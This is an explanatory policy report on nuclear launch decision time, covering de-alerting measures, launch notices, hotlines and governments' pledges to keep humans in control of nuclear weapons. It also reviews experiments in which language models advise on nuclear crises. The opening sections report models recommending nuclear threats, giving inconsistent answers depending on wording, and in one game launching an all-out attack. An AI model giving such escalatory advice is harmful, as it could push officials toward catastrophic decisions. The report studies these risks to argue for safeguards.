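These results are quickly becoming outdated. Payne tested Claude Sonnet 4, while the benchmark used version 4.5 and Touchent's test used 4.6. The most recent models in these experiments include Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, but by October 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had all released newer ones. The exact percentages should not be applied to those newer models. Sensitivity to wording is more likely to persist, since researchers found it in models from both 2024 and 2026.

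### Models that only advise

Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states, all except North Korea and Israel, have said in some form that humans will keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, according to Jensen and colleagues. If a language model affects such a decision, it will probably do so through the assessments and options that people see.

The risk therefore depends on both how often a model recommends a nuclear threat and how often people follow the recommendation. Nobody has measured the second rate in a nuclear setting. In the earlier aircraft experiment, cadets followed wrong AI advice 8.3 per cent of the time. If officials followed wrong advice at the same rate, and a model wrongly recommended a nuclear threat in 20 per cent of crises, its advice would lead to a threat in about 1.7 per cent of crises. The real figure could be much higher, because officials cannot check a recommendation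 against a guide, as one can with an aircraft. Officials who already favour a threat may also need little persuading.

Inconsistent answers could also take up decision time. If two command posts asked the same model the same question and received different recommendations, staff would have to use some of their few minutes to find out why. Asking several times and displaying the range of answers would at least show the uncertainty, whereas an officer who asks once sees a single confident reply. Jensen and colleagues also warn that a model with its own instructions, documents and tools may behave differently from the basic versions they tested, so a military would have to test the system it intends to use.

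None of these experiments requires a model to judge whether an attack is real, which is the most important question after a warning. Payne's first-strike scenario comes closest, because the models play with intelligence that an imminent nuclear attack is expected. Claude began one such game by returning its forces to their starting positions, citing significant gaps in the intelligence. In another, Gemini launched an all-out attack on the fourth turn, after its rival had issued three final warnings and had reportedly begun using nuclear weapons. Each example is a single game, so neither shows how the model usually behaves. The decisions also can't be judged right or wrong, because the scenario never establishes whether the intelligence was true and gives the models no second sensor to check it against.

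## Measures that would lengthen decision time

De-alerting is a physical or procedural change that makes a weapon slower to fire. Preparing a de-alerted weapon, like preparing one whose warhead is in storage, usually takes longer than an incoming missile's flight, so a leader has no deadline to launch before impact and has the whole preparation time to discover that a warning was false.

Other measures leave the weapons ready to launch but change the plans, the communications or the rules for using software. Governments can adopt these more easily, but most of them add little decision time.

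### The stand-downs of 1991

On 27 September 1991 President George H. W. Bush ordered American bombers off alert, along with 450 Minuteman II missiles that were due for retirement under a new arms treaty. Mikhail Gorbachev responded on 5 October that Soviet bombers and 503 land-based missiles would also come off alert.

The change to the bombers has lasted. Before it, some American crews waited beside aircraft loaded with nuclear weapons and could take off in minutes. Today they would need hours or days to arm the aircraft. For the missiles, technicians reportedly went to each silo and locked a switch that kept the engine from igniting, so a crew could not have launched a missile until someone returned to its silo. If 30 teams had each needed three hours per silo, they would have taken 45 hours to make all 450 missiles ready to launch again.

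Neither leader waited for a treaty or inspections, and no race to re-arm followed. Neither country is known to have put its bombers back on that kind of alert, even after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022. But relations in 1991 were unusually good, and both countries kept hundreds of other missiles ready to fire. The stand-downs are good evidence that governments can quickly take part of a force off alert and keep it off, but much weaker evidence of what would happen if a government took all its weapons off alert.

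### The 1994 pledge on targets

Bill Clinton and Boris Yeltsin agreed in January 1994 to stop routinely aiming their countries' missiles at each other by the end of May. The practice of aiming American silo missiles at the open ocean dates from this pledge.

The detargeting pledge added almost no decision time. Crews can load a wartime target in seconds during the normal launch sequence, so *L* hardly changes. The pledge helps only if a fault launches a missile without an order, and neither side could check that the other had complied. Supporters could fairly say that it cost nothing and reduced one kind of accident, but it does not protect against a launch ordered by a leader who believes a false warning.

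### Making missiles slower to fire

In their study for the UN's disarmament research institute, Kristensen and Matthew McKinzie of the Natural Resources Defense Council proposed that the United States and Russia take their remaining missiles off alert in phases. The two governments would develop ways to consult each other and verify each phase as they went.

The delay depends on the method. Locking a switch in each silo adds hours, or a couple of days for a large force. Removing an essential part from each missile and keeping it at the main base would probably add days. Storing warheads apart from the missiles adds the most, because they must be transported and fitted, as described earlier for China. If crews at each of the three American missile bases could refit two warheads a day, refitting 400 would take 67 days.

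However, 67 days is the time needed to ready the whole force. The first missile might be ready within hours, so a leader who reacted to a false warning by ordering the warheads put back on the missiles could have a few usable weapons the same day.

Submarines are harder to de-alert because a crew at sea can't collect warheads from a depot. Britain's submarines are officially at several days' notice to fire, which suggests that orders and procedures alone might be enough to de-alert them. A government could also lengthen an adversary's decision time by keeping its submarines far from the adversary's coast. In the 2013 model, the median risk fell by two-thirds when both countries did this.

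### A race to re-alert

The Obama administration rejected de-alerting in its 2010 policy review on the ground that an enemy might attack before the United States had finished putting its weapons back on alert. In a crisis, each side would have a reason to start re-alerting early for fear of being slower, and the preparations could look like the start of an attack.

Kristensen and McKinzie called the argument that taking forces off high alert would lead to a race to re-alert them in a crisis a "straw man". They pointed out that today's forces already have plans to raise their readiness in a crisis, so high alert does not prevent such a race. They would much prefer a race that took three months to one that took three hours, because leaders would have time to think.

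Simple arithmetic supports them, up to a point. If a country restores *N* warheads at a steady rate over a time *T*, and its rival notices after a delay δ and then works at the same speed, the first country's lead is

$$N\,\frac{\delta}{T}$$

If a country takes three months to make 400 warheads ready to launch, a rival that notices after one day is four or five warheads behind. If the process takes three hours, a rival that notices after one hour is 133 behind. The rival would also be 133 behind if it took 30 days to notice the three-month process, so a slower race is safer only if each side can see the other start.

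The comparison of three months with three hours does not answer a stronger version of the objection. To destroy the 400 American silo missiles today, an attacker would need at least one warhead for each. If the missiles' 400 warheads were stored in three depots, a handful of weapons might destroy them all. De-alerting therefore makes cheating more valuable. A country that had secretly kept ten missiles ready would have a large advantage, whereas ten extra ready missiles matter very little now.

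Keeping some submarines ready at sea removes most of that advantage. Four or five American boats with about 90 warheads each would still carry 360 to 450 warheads after an attack on the depots. The objection is therefore strong against de-alerting all weapons at once, but fairly weak against de-alerting silo missiles while submarines can still retaliate. The submarines that stay on alert can still launch missiles by mistake, even if their commanders are under less pressure to hurry.

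Slower forces might also deter less. An enemy planning a surprise attack could hope that the victim would be too disorganised afterwards to prepare its weapons. Kristensen replied that American intelligence agencies thought a Russian surprise first strike unlikely, but that judgement predates Russia's 2014 and 2022 invasions of Ukraine. Defenders of high alert can argue that such an attack is unlikely because the United States is ready for it, and nobody can test that claim without taking forces off high alert.

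### Verification, and steps that nobody can see

Satellites cannot see inside a closed silo, so verification would need inspectors. New START allowed each side up to ten inspections a year at bases with deployed weapons, during which inspectors could have the nose of one chosen missile opened and count the warheads. Similar inspections could confirm that missiles were empty, but they would miss a lot. Suppose a country secretly kept warheads on 40 of 400 missiles. If inspectors opened one missile at random on each of ten visits, the chance of finding at least one armed missile would be

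$$1 - 0.9^{10} \approx 0.65$$

With only ten armed missiles, the chance falls to about 22 per cent. Permanent monitors or seals on the silo lids would raise that chance, but they would require a new agreement, and nothing has replaced New START.

The analyst Podvig proposed in 2006 that governments disable some of their missiles without verification. He argued that the demand for visible and verifiable steps creates much of the danger, because a rival who sees that missiles are not ready may be tempted to attack, and one who sees crews making them ready again may panic. If a government quietly disabled some missiles without revealing which ones, an attacker would have to assume they all worked, and crews could restore them in a crisis without alarming anyone.

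Podvig's approach addresses both the race and the verification problem, and it still protects a country against its own mistaken launch. But it does not reassure the other side, which would still plan for missiles that might be fired within minutes. Military staff could also reverse the steps without the public or an ally finding out. The approach suits a government worried mainly about its own false alarms. Getting a rival to relax would require steps the rival can see.

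### Giving up launch on warning

A government could keep its missiles ready but decide not to fire them until a nuclear weapon had exploded. Planners would remove the options for launching under attack from the president's book, and crews would stop rehearsing them. This would replace Blair's seven minutes with hours or days, because the leader could retaliate from submarines at any time. The change would also be cheap, and because the missiles would stay armed, it would avoid a race to put them back on alert.

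The United States took a small step in this direction in 2013, when President Obama issued guidance directing the Pentagon to look for ways to reduce the role of launch under attack while keeping it as an option.

The main objection to a declared policy of keeping silo missiles in the ground is that an enemy who knew of it could plan to destroy them. Supporters reply that the submarines would survive and that an attacker could never be certain the policy would hold. But the same uncertainty means the policy may fail to restrain a frightened president, who could still fire a ready missile in minutes. A declared policy is therefore weaker protection than a locked switch, and it works best with a command system that can survive an attack.

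### Launch notices and hotlines

Launch notices help warning staff dismiss an alarm, perhaps in seconds rather than minutes. Under a 1988 US-Soviet agreement, the United States and Russia tell each other at least 24 hours before each test of an intercontinental or submarine-launched ballistic missile, and give the launch and impact areas. A notice must reach the radar crew to help. When Norway launched a rocket in 1995, a notice existed but the Russian radar crew did not have it.

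The 1988 agreement on launch notices is separate from New START and did not expire with it. When Russia suspended New START in 2023, it said it would keep sending launch notices. New START had its own, much larger exchange of notifications on the location and status of weapons, which ended with the treaty. A 2000 plan for a joint centre in Moscow, where Russian and American officers would have shared warning data as it arrived, was never carried out. It could have helped with real alarms as well as tests.

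Launch notification arrangements between other pairs of nuclear-armed states are less complete. India and Pakistan have notified each other of ballistic missile tests since 2005, but their agreement does not cover cruise missiles such as the one India fired by accident in 2022. China told the United States in advance about an intercontinental missile test over the Pacific in September 2024, though no standing agreement between them requires such notice.

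An announced test would be poor cover for an attack meant to disarm a large nuclear power. A notice covers a particular launch from a particular area, so dozens of missiles would not match it, and one missile could not disarm such a country.

Hotlines are much more useful in the hours before an alarm or after an accident than during the alarm itself. On 10 May 2025, for example, the Indian and Pakistani heads of military operations agreed a ceasefire by telephone. Washington and Moscow set up their hotline in 1963, after messages during the Cuban missile crisis had taken hours to arrive. It carries text, and writing, translating and delivering a message would use up much of a seven-minute window. A leader would also have to decide whether to believe a denial from the government that seemed to be attacking. Hotlines also work only if both sides are willing to use them. In February 2023 China's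 defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon.

| Measure | Time before a mistaken launch is possible | Can the other side check? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bombers off alert (1991) | Hours or days | Largely | Slower response |
| Changed targets (1994) | Seconds | No | Crews can undo it at once |
| Switches locked in silos | Hours to about two days | Only with inspections | Easy to reverse in secret |
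| Warheads stored apart | Hours for the first missile; weeks or months for a large force | Partly, by watching convoys and depots | Depots become targets |
| No launch on warning | Until after the first explosion, if leaders keep to it | No | Missiles could still fire in minutes |
| Launch notices | May save minutes of assessment | Yes, by watching the test | Cover only planned tests |
| Hotlines | Little within minutes; useful over hours | Not applicable | Need someone to answer |

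*The times for silos and stored warheads are the rough calculations above, not official figures.*

### Promises that a human decides

Governments have recently done more about AI than about alert levels. In 2021, the US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence recommended that states affirm that only humans can authorise the use of nuclear weapons. Chris McGuire, a former State Department specialist, told ChinaTalk that when he suggested such a statement that year, Pentagon officials found the idea weird. He said the statement went into the 2022 US nuclear policy review almost because those officials had bigger problems to deal with.

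On 16 November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Each government included the same sentence in its own account of the meeting. Pranay Vaddi, who worked on arms control at the White House, told ChinaTalk that he would not call this an agreement. In War on the Rocks, Scharre and Depp call the affirmation a valuable first step.

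The Arms Control Association's fact sheet *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*, reviewed in July 2026, collects the statements of the seven nuclear-armed states that have promised human control. The statements differ in wording, which matters because a promise that covers only the decision itself still allows software to shape everything a leader hears beforehand.

| State | What it has said | Does it cover the information that leads to a decision? |
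|---|---|---|
| United States | A human in the loop for informing and executing the president's decisions (restated May 2026) | Yes |
| United Kingdom | Human political control at all times; joined the French and American wording in 2022 | Yes |
| France | Human control over all actions critical to informing and executing decisions (2022) | Yes |
| Russia | Human judgement plays a decisive role (2026) | Unclear |
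| China | Human control over the decision (2024); humans ultimately responsible for weapon systems (2025) | Unclear |
| India | Decisions on nuclear weapons stay under human control (February 2026) | No |
| Pakistan | Supports the principle and urges others to endorse it; also endorsed a 2024 summit text close to the French wording | Yes, through that text |

*Source for the statements: Arms Control Association.*

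The US law is narrower than the government's own policy. Section 1638 of the defence act for 2025 protects the principle of "positive human actions" in carrying out the president's decisions but does not cover the assessment of a warning. According to the fact sheet, the nuclear-armed states have not agreed on definitions or limits for AI in nuclear operations, and the major ones are not discussing how to put the principle into practice. Russia has objected to putting terms such as "meaningful human control" into international agreements because they have no clear legal definition.

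The UN General Assembly adopted the non-binding resolution 80/23, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), on 1 December 2025. It demands human control and oversight of nuclear command systems but does not call for a ban on AI in them. It urges nuclear-armed states to publish policies that put this control and oversight into practice, and to tell other governments voluntarily how they do it. The resolution is one of the few official texts to mention time, listing "shortened action and response windows" among the dangers.

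The vote was 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions. The United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* (2025) lists six nuclear-armed states among the nine opponents: the United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel and North Korea. Mennesson and Harjani (2026) write in *Global Governance of the AI–Nuclear Nexus* that every nuclear weapons state either opposed the text or abstained. China must therefore have abstained, as must India and Pakistan if the statement covers all nine nuclear-armed states.

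Four governments that promise human control therefore voted against a resolution calling for it. The American delegation had complained that a companion resolution on military AI could lead to a global governance regime, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*. Britain and France did not vote against the companion resolution, so they probably objected to something in the nuclear one. The nuclear resolution goes further than their promises because it covers whole command systems and calls on governments to explain how they keep control.

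Little had changed by the end of 2026. The review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty ended in May without consensus, according to Jiji Press' *U.N. Panel Adopts Japan-Led Nuke Abolition Resolution* (2026). In October India again told a UN committee that humans should make the decision to use nuclear weapons. News India Times' *India Pushes For "Human-in-the-Loop" AI Controls and Legal No-First-Use Pledges* (2026) adds that India has sponsored a resolution on high alert since 1998 and has been advocating de-alerting, so it is among the few nuclear-armed states to press for both human control and de-alerting. On 4 December the 75 parties to the treaty banning nuclear weapons called on nuclear-armed states to keep their weapons under human control. All nine nuclear-armed states stayed away from the conference, according to an Associated Press report in 95.5 WSB's *UN conference urges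 nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons* (2026).

The pledges may also be least reliable when they are most needed. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) doubt that every nuclear power would keep them. They think automated launch might appeal to a weaker state that was losing ground, and cite the Soviet Perimeter system as a precedent.

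### Rules that would give the human more time

The pledges rule out launch by a machine alone, which is valuable, but they set no minimum decision time. A president who hears of an attack ten seconds before the deadline and approves the option on the screen has still made a human decision. No term in the formula $D = F - W - L$ depends on whether a person or a machine decides.

The fastest missiles between India and Pakistan would land before a person could respond, so a government that kept the launch decision in human hands would have to absorb the attack before retaliating. A leader could evade this constraint by giving officers standing orders and calling that a human decision.

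An article in the Arms Control Association's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) calls for agreements that turn the broad principle into operational safeguards. The most direct safeguard for decision time would be a rule that gives any minutes saved by software to the president or the officers who compare sensor readings, and forbids planners to shorten the schedule instead. If software cut assessment from three minutes to one, for example, the other two would go to them. Without such a rule, the routine may simply get faster without giving anyone more time to decide, as seems to have happened in the targeting work before the Minab strike.

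A second safeguard would require both satellites and radars to detect incoming missiles before anyone offers the president an option to launch under attack. AI analysis of the satellite data would not count as a separate source. The rule would not add decision time, and in Blair's schedule it could use up five of the president's seven minutes, because the radars may not confirm an attack until the fifteenth minute. For a missile from a nearby submarine, it would usually mean waiting for the explosion. But it would prevent a single faulty sensor or program from starting a launch.

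Governments could also bar software from raising alert levels or launching aircraft on its own, and tell staff not to treat a software failure in a crisis as a sign of attack. The president's briefing could begin with the number of warheads that would survive if the president waited, which may reduce the feeling of a need to hurry.

A president could ignore these rules, and slower procedures would be a disadvantage if the attack were real. But the rules would mostly bind the warning staff, who already follow written procedures and do their work before the president joins the call. Exercises could test whether the staff comply. A legislature could require the military to record how many minutes the person playing the president had for the decision in each drill, and to report whether that number fell after new software arrived.

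Other countries could not check any of this. Vaddi points out that governments keep their military use of AI secret, and Rendall and colleagues note that AI is much harder to count than planes or missiles. But Podvig's argument for unseen de-alerting also applies here, because a rule that stops a government from acting on its own false alarm works whether or not its rivals believe the rule exists.
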